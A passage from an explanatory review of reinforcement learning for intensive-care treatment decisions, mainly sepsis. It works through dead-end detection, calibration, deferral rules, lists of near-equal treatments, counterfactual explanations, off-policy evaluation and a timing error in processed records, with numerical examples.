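The sum is the lowest possible probability of death after treatment a, because clinicians may not give the best treatment later on. In the worked example, this minimum is 19% for the vasopressor if the policy's follow-up is the best available. The risk is 22% with the unit's usual follow-up.

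Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. In theory, Q_D is −1 in a dead-end, but they raised a red flag when the median Q_D across the 25 treatments fell below −0.25, an estimated 25% risk of death, and the recovery network agreed. They chose this threshold because it best separated patients who died from those who survived. They also note that such networks tend to overestimate values, which makes death look less likely than it is.

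The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, the method flagged 2.7% of those who died as already in a dead-end, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. If both percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and, because survivors were far more numerous, about five who lived. A clinician who took "dead-end" literally would then have been wrong about five of those thirteen patients.

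Flags that persisted were more reliable. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. That is roughly 92 deaths and 13 survivors, so about one in eight patients with a flag this long lived.

The records can also make a death look unavoidable when it followed from a decision to stop treatment. The team's definition of death includes cases where clinicians disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. A network trained on such cases may learn to identify patients clinicians gave up on. If clinicians then withdrew treatment because of a flag, the resulting deaths would seem to confirm it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

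*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) uses a distributional method to replace the average return with the average of the worst returns. It also adds a training penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the records. In 6,188 patients with sepsis, the new method warned about 10 hours earlier on average than the previous one. Its score for separating patients who died from survivors was 0.79, up from 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

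The earlier warnings are weak evidence of improvement. A worst-case average is never higher than an ordinary average, so with the same thresholds it tends to flag every patient sooner. Warnings came earlier by a very similar amount for survivors and for patients who died. The rise from 0.66 to 0.79 is better evidence, because that measure accounts for false alarms.

But that rise probably has little to do with attention to the worst outcomes. When the only reward is −1 for death, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is −10 times the probability of death, with a floor of −1. A patient with a 5% risk scores −0.5, and everyone with a risk of 10% or more scores −1. An exact calculation would rank patients no better than the probability of death does. More likely, the networks learned better. Adding only the penalty to the old method raised its score to 0.77, and distributional learning without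 the penalty reached the same level.

### Whether the predicted probabilities are right

Predictions are calibrated if, among patients given an 81% chance of survival, about 81% survive. A hospital can check this for a tool that predicts survival under usual care by waiting for the outcomes. When the 81% is an estimate for a policy, it is the chance of survival if clinicians follow the policy from now on. Clinicians weren't following the policy in past records, so the survival rates in those records can't directly show whether the estimate is calibrated.

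van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only one step at a time. They group states with the same predicted value and compare that value with what comes next:

v(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)] over all states with the same predicted value

In the worked example, the starting state has a value of 62 because the model predicts that 70% of patients will reach the stable state (80) and 30% the worse state (20). If only 60% of patients in the records become stable, the average is 56, so the predicted value was 6 points too high. The developer can then lower the predictions for that group without retraining the model.

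This is a weak test, as van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge, because errors within a group can cancel out. If half the patients with a predicted survival of 81% really have a 91% chance and the other half 71%, the prediction is calibrated even though it is 10 points off for every patient. Small errors at each step can also add up. The paper's limit on the total error includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the AI Clinician's discount factor, so an average calibration error of one point would still allow predictions to be off by 100 points.

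The check is hardest for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. If a policy recommends the vasopressor and only 20 of 420 similar patients received it, each of those 20 must be weighted to count as 21 patients. The method can also use a model to predict what would have happened to the other 400 if they had received it, and its results hold if either the weights or the model is right. But the model's predictions are least reliable when few patients received the treatment, which is also when the check depends on them most.

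Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on artificial data and a simulated robot, not on patient data. With the robot, recalibration cut the calibration error by about a fifth but left the error in the estimated value of whole policies almost unchanged. Better calibration doesn't necessarily help a model distinguish between patients or between policies.

### Withholding advice when data are thin

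If a system can't support a recommendation, it can leave the decision to the clinician. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, recommend a treatment only if it meets two conditions:

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

Here n is the number of times clinicians gave treatment a in state s or similar states, and N is a minimum that the designer chooses. Q is the value of the treatment and V is the value of usual care, both assuming clinicians continue as before. If no treatment qualifies, the system displays "DEFER".

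With N = 50, the system would give no advice in the worked example. Only 20 past patients received the vasopressor. Fluid was given to 400, but its value of 56 is slightly below the average for usual care, which includes the patients given the vasopressor.

The system deferred more than 95% of the time on records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. Sharma and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a physician can quickly review the few remaining recommendations. Of the four methods they compared, only theirs had a higher estimated value than clinicians' practice, though estimates of a whole policy's value also have wide uncertainty.

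Meeting a minimum patient count doesn't show that a treatment is better. With 50 vasopressor patients instead of 20, the system would recommend the vasopressor, but the 95% interval would still run from about −9 to +15 points. Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the policy could be than usual care. At a discount factor of 0.99 and N = 50, however, that limit is many times larger than the greatest possible loss, so it gives a clinician no reassurance.

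A minimum count also doesn't deal with confounding. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes a broader rule for treatment decisions. The system makes no recommendation if the statistical uncertainty is too high, if there are no comparable patients on the other treatment, or if a plausible amount of hidden confounding could change the answer. For the last condition, the designer has to specify how strongly unrecorded factors might have influenced who got which treatment. In the earlier example of confounding, allowing for a strong influence would have led the system to withhold its confident but wrong advice. How strong an influence to allow for can't be determined from the records, so clinicians who know what the records leave out should judge it.

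Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Delphi* that cautious methods that penalize or filter out rare treatments may block some that are effective. If a hospital has hardly ever tried a good treatment, it will have too few records to support recommending it, and a system that always defers to usual practice will never add more.

### Showing uncertainty to clinicians

Festor and colleagues sketched a screen that shows a confidence score for the recommendation, based on knowledge uncertainty, and separately shows how much the patient's outcome could vary. They did not test it with clinicians. They also suggested that clinicians could concentrate on the cases with the most uncertainty and leave the others to the AI. That would be risky, since confounding can result in a high confidence score for a wrong recommendation.

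A number labelled "confidence" is easy to misread. Delphi, a sepsis system that combines Q-values with written rules, gives a confidence for each rule in its explanations. In Tao and colleagues' example, one rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose when blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Its confidence is 0.8, which indicates that the rule appears often in successful courses of treatment. This is not the chance that the treatment will work or that the recommendation is right, although a clinician could reasonably read it as either.

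In a blinded comparison, eight intensive care physicians rated Delphi about 9% higher on both understandability and trust than the treatments clinicians had originally given. These ratings don't show whether the physicians understood the confidence figures, because the study didn't test those figures separately.

Plain counts may be easier to read correctly. For example, "Of 20 similar patients given a vasopressor, 16 survived; of 400 given fluid, 312 survived" shows both the risk of death and the amount of data. Such counts are also close to the "true data" that fellows asked for in the 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues. The display would still need to state what makes the patients similar and what treatment they received afterwards.

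## What the alternative treatments are and how they compare

The AI Clinician often gives several treatments nearly the same value, so a random difference of half a point can decide which one the clinician sees. When two treatments offer about the same chance of survival, the choice should depend on side effects, the patient's wishes, or what the unit has available. The AI Clinician's reward includes none of these, so the clinician is better able to choose than the policy.

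Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, expected a reward based only on survival to produce many near-ties between treatments. They proposed a set-valued policy, which lists treatments for each state and lets the clinician choose among them.

### Listing every treatment close to the best

A simple rule would keep every treatment whose value is within a chosen fraction, ζ (zeta), of the best one:

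keep treatment a if Q\*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V\*(s)

V\*(s) is the value of the best treatment in state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of treatment a in that state. Both assume the best treatment at every later step. In the worked example, the vasopressor has a value of 62 and fluid has a value of 56. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is 0.90 × 62 = 55.8, so fluid stays on the list. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 58.9, so fluid drops off.

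If the designer scores survival as 1 and death as 0, instead of +100 and −100, the list changes, even though the patients, the drugs and the predicted survival rates of 81% and 78% stay the same.

| Reward for survival and death | Vasopressor | Fluid | Threshold at 5% | Is fluid on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −100 | 62 | 56 | 58.9 | No |
| 1 and 0 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.7695 | Yes |

On the first scale, zero means a 50% chance of survival, so 5% of the best value is 3.1 points, or 1.55 percentage points of survival. On the second, zero means certain death, so 5% of the best value is 4.05 percentage points. Fluid is 3 percentage points behind the best treatment, so it makes the list on the second scale but not on the first. A clinician who reads that the list contains treatments "within 5% of the best" can't tell which cutoff was used.

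The rule fails when the best treatment has a negative value. If that value is −20 (a 40% chance of survival), the threshold is 0.95 × −20 = −19, which even the best treatment doesn't reach. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the best value is never negative, which is guaranteed if no reward is negative. But in their sepsis experiment they scored death as −100, and they had to add an exception to the algorithm for states with a negative value.

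They also considered a fixed margin of the same number of points in every state, but preferred a percentage because a loss that is acceptable in a healthy patient could be devastating in a sick one. With rewards of +100 and −100, a 5% tolerance does become stricter as patients get sicker. It allows the chance of survival to fall by 2 percentage points when the best treatment gives a 90% chance, by half a percentage point at 60%, and not at all at 50%. A designer could get the same protection more openly by setting the margin in survival, for example 2 percentage points for stable patients and half a percentage point for very ill ones. Clinicians could then dispute the margin, and it would mean the same on any reward scale.

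### Allowing for later choices from the list

The simple rule assumes that clinicians will choose the best treatment at every later step, but they'll be choosing from lists at those steps too. Suppose survival scores 1 and death 0. The list for the stable state has two treatments, with survival of 90% and 87%. The list for the worse state also has two, with survival of 60% and 58%. Every listed treatment is within 5% of the best one for its state.

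| Clinicians' later choices | Survival with vasopressor now | Survival with fluid now |
|---|---|---|
| Best treatment on each list | 81% | 78% |
| Worst treatment on each list | 78.3% | 75.4% |

A clinician who gives fluid now and picks the worse option later ends up at 75.4%. That is about 7% below the best possible result, even though every choice came from a list meant to limit the loss to 5%. The AI Clinician makes about 14 decisions per patient, so the losses could grow much larger.

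Tang and colleagues deal with this by valuing each treatment as if clinicians will pick the worst treatment on every later list:

V(s) = lowest Q(s, a) among the treatments on the list for s

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of V(next state)

A treatment stays on the list only if this more cautious value is at least (1 − ζ) × V\*(s). In the example, the threshold is 76.95%, so the vasopressor stays and fluid drops off. The algorithm first learns V\* in the usual way. It then works through patients' records one step at a time:

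1. Look up the state that followed the treatment.
2. Make a provisional list for that state from the current estimates.
3. Update the value of the treatment, using the worst treatment on that list. If the list is empty, use the best treatment available.

In a grid game, the simple rule exceeded its tolerance at settings below 4%, while the cautious rule stayed within it. But the cautious rule doesn't always have a solution. Tang and colleagues describe a case where adding an action to the list lets the program loop forever, which makes the action too poor to list. Removing the action eliminates the loop, which makes the action good enough to list again.

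They prove that there is exactly one solution if no reward is negative and no state can recur. Neither condition holds in their sepsis experiment, because death has a reward of −100 and a patient can improve and then relapse into an earlier state. Including time in the state would prevent recurrence. The method was also less stable in simulations when the discount factor was close to 1, and the sepsis experiment used 0.99.

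### Near-equal treatments in sepsis

The sepsis experiment used records of 20,940 patients from the same database as the AI Clinician, and the same number of states and dose pairs. On a critical care physician's advice, the team raised the fluid levels, so that the highest began at 2 litres per four hours instead of 530 mL. In each state, they allowed only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times in that state.

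With a tolerance of 5%, half of the states had more than one treatment on the list. The estimated value of choosing from the lists was 3% or 8% lower than always choosing the best treatment, depending on the estimation method.

Many lists contained neighbouring doses, such as similar amounts of fluid with no vasopressor. These lists are useful at the bedside because they show clinicians that the exact dose matters little. But other lists treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equal to no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way. Confounding could produce the same pattern by hiding a real benefit of the highest doses. A hospital would need to rule that out before presenting the two options as equivalent.

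Healthier states had longer lists. Tang and colleagues think this is because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. That may be true, but the percentage rule would produce some of this pattern anyway, since it allows a larger loss of survival in healthier patients.

### Why this treatment and not another

A list doesn't explain how its treatments differ. Clinicians who expected fluid and saw a vasopressor wanted to know why the policy preferred one to the other. An answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation. One way to produce it, which van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, is to compare what each course of action is likely to lead to:

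1. The user names an alternative, which can be a single action or a sequence.
2. The program raises the values of the actions the user named until they beat the policy's own choices. This creates an alternative policy, which follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the learned policy.
3. A model of how states change simulates both policies.
4. Separate classifiers translate the simulated states into terms the user knows.
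5. The explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy and not under the other.

This would let a clinician ask about giving fluid now and a vasopressor at the next step. The AI Clinician has no separate Q-value for that plan.

The comparison can miss a difference between treatments when outcomes depend on chance. One option in the paper is to simulate only the most likely course under each policy. In the worked example, the most likely course with either treatment is that the patient stabilizes and then survives, so the program would report no difference, even though the vasopressor saves 3 more patients in every 100. Frequencies would show the difference: "Of 100 patients, 70 stabilize and 81 survive with the vasopressor, while 60 stabilize and 78 survive with fluid."

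The explanation can be no better than the model that simulates the consequences of treatment, and confounding in the records will bias those simulations. But a randomized trial could check the predictions, because they are averages over many patients.

In a pilot study, 82 people compared example explanations for a character crossing a grid with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move in this game was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The preference may not apply to sepsis, where the best next dose is seldom clear. The study also measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them decide.

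Contrastive explanations also have a drawback, which is that the reader has to keep the other policy in mind. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a known one. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. Two doses are much easier to keep in mind than two policies, so this result is a stronger argument against contrastive summaries of a whole policy than against answers to "why not fluid?"

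### What would have happened to this patient

When a patient dies after receiving fluid, a clinician may ask whether the vasopressor would have saved them. This is a counterfactual question. The predicted survival of 81% with the vasopressor doesn't answer it, because that figure includes patients who would have survived on either treatment, and this patient died on fluid.

Even perfect records are not enough to answer the question. The table shows two made-up groups of 100 patients. Each row gives the number of patients who would respond to the two drugs in a particular way.

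| Patients who would | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| survive on either drug | 78 | 59 |
| survive only with the vasopressor | 3 | 22 |
| survive only with fluid | 0 | 19 |
| die on either drug | 19 | 0 |
| Survival if all receive the vasopressor | 81% | 81% |
| Survival if all receive fluid | 78% | 78% |

In both groups, 22 patients die if everyone receives fluid. The vasopressor would have saved 3 of those 22 (14%) in the first group and all 22 in the second. Each patient receives only one of the drugs, so nobody can observe which row a patient belongs to. The records and the results of a randomized trial of any size would look the same for both groups, so any single answer between 14% and 100% depends on an assumption.

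Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, explicitly assume that a different treatment could have led to a different result only if it made that result more likely relative to the one that actually occurred. When only two results are possible, this means no patient responds against the average trend, as in the first group.

They build the assumption into a causal model that treats chance as a set of hidden random numbers:

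next state = the state j with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of state j under the chosen treatment, and gⱼ is a random number drawn for that state from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. To replay a patient's course, the program finds random numbers that fit what happened. It keeps those numbers, substitutes the probabilities for the other treatment, and finds which state scores highest.

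In the worked example, the chance of getting worse is 30% with the vasopressor and 40% with fluid. For a patient who got worse on the vasopressor, the model puts the chance that they would also have got worse on fluid at 100%. For a patient who stabilized on the vasopressor, it puts that chance at one in seven.

The first conclusion is hard to accept in clinical practice, because a vasopressor can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm in a patient who would have done well on fluid. When there are only two possible results, the assumption implies that no such patient can exist. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their causal model from others that fit the same probabilities.

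They mainly use the method to find errors in a policy, which depends less on this assumption. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis who received nearly ideal treatment, removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a policy on the remaining data. The learned policy was worse than the original treatment, although it scored better on standard estimates. They then generated five counterfactual courses for each patient.

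About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the policy. In one such case that Oberst and Sontag examined, the policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the patient was quickly discharged in the counterfactual courses. The model had learned to predict discharge when treatment stops and the other three vital signs are normal.

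A clinician reviewing the full chart would see at once that this prediction was wrong and would learn what the model was missing, provided the chart contained the missing fact. If the treating clinicians had acted on something nobody wrote down, the reviewer might find the prediction believable.

### Finding small changes to a past course

When a review does look for missed opportunities, an entirely different course of treatment is hard to learn from. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best course that changes at most k of the decisions. With r steps to go and c changes left, the best achievable result from state s is the larger of two values:

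- keep the actual decision: R(s, actual a) + average of h(next state, r − 1, c)
- change it: the highest value of R(s, a) + average of h(next state, r − 1, c − 1) over the other actions

Here h is the best result achievable from the next state onward. The averages use Oberst and Sontag's causal model, so the method depends on the same assumption.

The team applied it to 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five severity levels, and the action was the theme of each weekly session, chosen from 11. For most patients, the best changes improved the predicted result only slightly. The average improvement was above 3% for a fifth of the patients.

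Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to suggest that most therapists' choices were close to the best possible. There may also have been too little data to reveal better choices. The 73 patients had up to 20 sessions each, which gives at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. The method also excluded each theme at any severity where no therapist had used it.

For one patient, changing up to three sessions improved the predicted result by 9.5%. The changes often replaced cognitive restructuring (questioning negative thoughts) with behavioural activation (planning rewarding activities), especially when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms.

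The program chooses these changes with hindsight, after working out how chance affected this patient, so it can recommend changing a decision that was the best one at the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues caution that their results don't suggest malpractice. A hospital that used such a display in case reviews would have to make this clear, or clinicians would mistake the effects of bad luck for their own errors.

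Counting changed decisions works poorly for doses, because a slightly larger dose would count as much as a tenfold one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of each change instead:

distance = Σ |actual dose − new dose| / (actual dose + δ)

The small number δ prevents division by zero. Doubling a dose or stopping the drug adds about 1 to the distance. Starting a drug the patient wasn't receiving can add far more, because the formula then divides by δ alone. To find a course with a higher total reward and as small a distance as possible, the program maximizes the reward minus λ times the distance, where λ is a weight.

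The team tested this on an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. In one example, covering an hour of insulin doses at three-minute intervals, the total reward rose from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, a little more than doubling one dose. A clinician would still need to know how that 0.9-point gain translates into minutes at a safe glucose level. The method can also follow a fixed prescription, such as 0.03 units of insulin per step whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

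Dong and colleagues present their method as independent of causal models, but they avoid the causal assumption by answering a different question. The program reruns the simulator from the same starting point with new chance events, so the new course may turn out better through luck. Suppose a patient in the worked example received the vasopressor and died. Ten new simulations with the same drug would almost certainly include a survivor, and the program could present that survivor's course as a better one at a distance of zero.

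Luck may matter less in a glucose simulator than in sepsis. But in a moon-landing game used as a second test, rerunning the original policy produced a better course for 61% of cases in one setting and 50% in another. The method also needs a trustworthy simulator. For sepsis, a simulator built from hospital records would reintroduce confounding.

### Keeping to treatments that clinicians commonly use

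Another approach restricts the alternatives to familiar treatments from the start. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, Matsson (2025) trains a decision tree to predict which treatments clinicians choose. The tree sorts patients into groups by simple rules, such as whether a reading is above a certain level. The new policy can then choose only from the most common treatments in each group, with or without taking their recorded outcomes into account. The designer decides how many treatments to allow.

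The main advantage is that the records contain many patients who received what the policy recommends. This matters because, as Matsson puts it, "what is not observed in the data cannot be evaluated". If clinicians choose the policy's treatment 90% of the time at each of 14 steps, independently of their earlier choices, about 23% of patients will have followed the policy throughout. If clinicians choose it half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 will have done so.

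Matsson applied the approach to sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug between visits, so one version of the model first predicts whether the clinician will change the drug and then which drug comes next. Clinicians in an American arthritis registry varied widely in what they prescribed after a patient's first advanced drug. Matsson argues that a policy based on common choices could reduce unwarranted variation, and found such a policy a promising alternative to current practice, particularly in arthritis. The value estimates for reinforcement learning policies often varied too much to be of clear practical use.

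Like other cautious methods, this one can miss a rare treatment that works better. In the example with 20 vasopressor patients and 400 fluid patients, a policy limited to the most common treatment would always recommend fluid. Allowing the two most common treatments would let the policy recommend the vasopressor, but the estimate of the vasopressor's value would still depend on 20 patients.

Common treatments can also be wrong. Clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated 54% of the time, a decision that Festor and colleagues counted as unsafe. A policy based on the most common choice could recommend this for every patient in that situation, and a screen that showed "54% of clinicians did this" would make it look like accepted practice.

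Such a display could make an error more common over time. If 54% of clinicians already make the error and the display persuades one in five of the others to make it too, the share rises to 63%. A new display built from the resulting records would, at the same rate, raise it to 71%. Later models would also have fewer examples of the better treatment to learn from.

How often clinicians chose a treatment shows whether it is familiar and roughly how much data there is about it, but not whether it works. The ranked list in the 2023 sepsis study showed these frequencies in colour beside the policy's values, which at least keeps the two separate. A hospital could also have specialists remove dangerous options before anyone sees the list.

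Matsson describes a tool that could help with that review. It selects a few real patients who represent typical situations and compares the new policy with usual practice for each one. Specialists could then assess whether usual practice, as well as the new policy, was right in these cases. Some of the specialists should come from other hospitals, because those who share a unit's habits are likely to miss its errors.

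## Whether the policy as a whole has been shown to work

A policy may not improve survival even if specialists find every recommendation they review reasonable. Before using the tool, several clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study wanted a randomized trial or data showing that patients did better when clinicians followed its advice. Murray, Bauer and colleagues point out in *ABC’S of AI* (2026) that most studies of AI tools in critical care stop before using them on patients. Developers usually offer off-policy evaluation instead, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under the policy.

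### Reweighting past patients

Weighted importance sampling, a widely used method, uses the records of patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was rarer. If clinicians gave a treatment to one patient in five, the patient who received it counts for all five.

A stay in intensive care involves many decisions, so the program multiplies these factors together. The weight of patient i is:

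wᵢ = product over all steps of [ π(a | s) / b(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the chance that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and b(a | s) is how often clinicians chose it in that state. Most learned policies recommend a single treatment per state. The top of the fraction is then 1 if the patient received that treatment and 0 if not, so one departure from the policy removes the patient from the calculation. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, G:

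estimate = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose the records contain three patients with two decisions each. Survival scores +100 and death −100, with no discounting.

| Patient | First treatment | Second treatment | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same as policy (clinicians chose it 50% of the time) | Same as policy (20%) | 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10 | +100 |
| B | Same as policy (50%) | Same as policy (80%) | 1/0.5 × 1/0.8 = 2.5 | −100 |
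| C | Same as policy (50%) | Different | 0 | +100 |

estimate = (10 × 100 + 2.5 × (−100) + 0 × 100) / (10 + 2.5 + 0) = 60

The three patients' actual returns average 33, so the policy appears to be 27 points better than the clinicians. This difference corresponds to a survival rate of 80% under the policy, compared with 67% under the clinicians.

An older version of the method divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. In this example it would give 250, which is impossible because the highest possible return is 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within range, but the estimate then depends heavily on the results of the few patients with large weights. If only one patient in the records matched the policy throughout, the estimate would be that patient's result.

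### Why few records count

Statisticians use the effective sample size to describe how much data a weighted average really contains:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for the three patients is 12.5² / (10² + 2.5²), or about 1.5, so the estimate of 60 is about as reliable as an average of one or two patients.

With more decisions, the weights become far more uneven. A patient whose treatment matched the policy at all 14 steps has a weight of 4.4 if clinicians chose that treatment 90% of the time at each step, and 16,384 if they chose it half the time. A patient in the second case counts as much as 3,700 patients in the first.

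In 237 of the AI Clinician's states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time. At least 95% of patients who pass through such a state get a weight of zero, and the rest have theirs multiplied by 20 or more. An estimate can therefore depend on a small fraction of the admissions in a study, even if the study starts with many thousands.

The weights also depend on b, which researchers have to estimate. If clinicians had really chosen patient A's second treatment 10% of the time instead of 20%, that patient's weight would be 20 and the estimate would rise from 60 to 78, even though the policy and the patients were the same.

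Developers can keep more records by softening the policy. For instance, they assume that it makes its usual recommendation 99% of the time and a different one otherwise, which gives patient C a small weight instead of none. But the policy they evaluate then differs slightly from the one clinicians would see.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It works backwards from the outcomes, as in training, but keeps the policy fixed:

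Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) ]

This estimate uses every recorded step, including patient C's first treatment. But the program has to estimate the value of treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and it can assign high confidence to wrong estimates. Neither method removes confounding by factors missing from the records.

### Criticism of the evidence for the AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the policy's value was reliably higher than that of clinicians' treatment. They also found that mortality in a separate set of hospitals was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's.

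Earlier that year, Gottesman and colleagues had warned about both kinds of evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They explained that estimates of a policy's value can vary widely with the sample, and that confounding can distort simpler comparisons.

The comparison of matching and non-matching doses can mislead in the same way as the one by Tan and colleagues, because the sickest patients get the largest doses. This test would make even a policy that never gave anyone fluid or a vasopressor seem to save lives.

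*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a related warning from Gottesman and colleagues (2019). Hospital records are weighted towards serious illness, because mild cases rarely need treatment. A naive program could treat any drug as a cause of death, since healthy people don't receive it.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) instead examined the courses of treatment that the policy would have given to individual patients. A policy can have a high average value and still give a patient a course of treatment that no clinician would accept. An intensive care doctor can recognize such a course without knowing how to calculate a weight.

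These objections show that the AI Clinician's estimated advantage is weak evidence of benefit, not that it would harm patients. Researchers have since proposed further estimation methods. For example, Yu and Huang (2023) do so in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, which describes a "severe evaluation challenge" in the field. Better methods can make more efficient use of the matching patients, but they can't add more where there were hardly any.

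### Showing experts the records behind an estimate

Clinicians can't check an estimate of 60 by looking at it, but they can check a patient's chart. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) built on this in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. Their method finds the observations whose removal would change the estimate most and shows them to experts. The principle is:

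influence of a record = estimate with all records − estimate without that record

The three-patient example shows how much this can reveal:

| Record removed | New estimate | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | 160 |
| B | 100 | −40 |
| C | 60 | 0 |

The case for the policy depends on patient A. A clinician could check the patient's chart to see whether the recorded dose was really given, whether a blood pressure reading was a typing error, and whether the patient was already recovering for some other reason. The developers can remove the record and recalculate if it is faulty, but even if it is sound, the claim still depends on one person.

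Gottesman and colleagues mainly applied this to fitted Q-evaluation, where each record is a single step in a patient's course. They found an efficient way to calculate each step's influence and tested the method on medical simulations and intensive care data. They used it to find limitations in an evaluation that a confidence interval might not show.

The method works best when a few bad records distort the result, but confounding is usually spread across all the records. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where confounding made the better drug look worse, removing any one patient would hardly change the result, and each chart would look ordinary.

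Reviewers can add their own bias if they know how the patient fared. A doctor who believes in the policy will find it easier to call a record unreliable when the patient died. Hiding the outcome until the reviewer has judged the record would reduce this bias.

Matching is another way to make an evaluation readable. It compares similar patients who received different treatments, so a clinician can look at a matched pair and judge whether the two patients were really alike. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) apply it to ventilator settings in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, and they say that a lack of interpretability has held back clinical use in this area.

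### A timing error that standard tests missed

In 2026, Shengpu Tang, who had led the work on lists of near-equal treatments, published *Off by a beat* with three colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found the same timing error in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they examined, including their own earlier work.

The error comes from cutting records into steps of equal length. A program can calculate a patient's average blood pressure for a step only after the step ends, but clinicians choose the treatment at the start or partway through. If the program pairs the average with the treatment from the same step, the "state" includes readings taken after the treatment began.

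Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 at 08:00. The clinician starts a vasopressor at 09:00, and the pressure rises to 75 and stays there until noon. The average for the four hours is 70. In the averaged record, a patient with a pressure of 70 received a vasopressor, although the clinician was treating a pressure of 55.

This can reverse a recommendation. In the worked example, 90% of the patients who stabilize on the vasopressor survive, compared with 60% of those who get worse. If all these patients start with a pressure of 55, those who respond move into the state for a pressure of 70, and only those who don't respond remain in the state for 55. The recorded survival rate for the vasopressor at a pressure of 55 will then be 60%, although the true rate is 81%.

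If fluid takes longer than four hours to raise the pressure, patients given fluid remain in the state for a pressure of 55 and keep their true survival rate of 78%. The policy will recommend fluid there, although the vasopressor is better. At a pressure of 70, the vasopressor will appear to have a survival rate of 90%, so the policy may recommend it to patients who don't need it.

In Tang's simulations, policies trained on misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, but did not change overall mortality. After the team corrected the error, simulated mortality fell by 8–10%. The correction simply pairs each treatment with the summary of the previous step, so the vasopressor started at 09:00 goes with the readings from 04:00 to 08:00.

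The simulated fall in mortality is better evidence that the error matters than that a corrected policy would save lives. The simulations used real clinical data, but nobody treated patients according to the corrected policy.

Ordinary testing didn't reveal the error because researchers prepared the test records the same way as the training records. In the example, test patients with an average pressure of 70 who received a vasopressor would also survive 90% of the time, so the prediction would look accurate. It would also look accurate on a second hospital's data if the researchers cut those records into steps the same way. The problem would appear only at the bedside, where the readings from the next four hours don't exist yet.

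*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a separate problem with fixed steps. Clinicians make decisions at irregular times, but the processed records make the decisions look regularly spaced. In a simple grid game and a diabetes simulator, policies trained on such records performed poorly when the timing of decisions varied. As with misalignment, the paper concludes that retrospective tests on records processed the same way can't detect the weakness.

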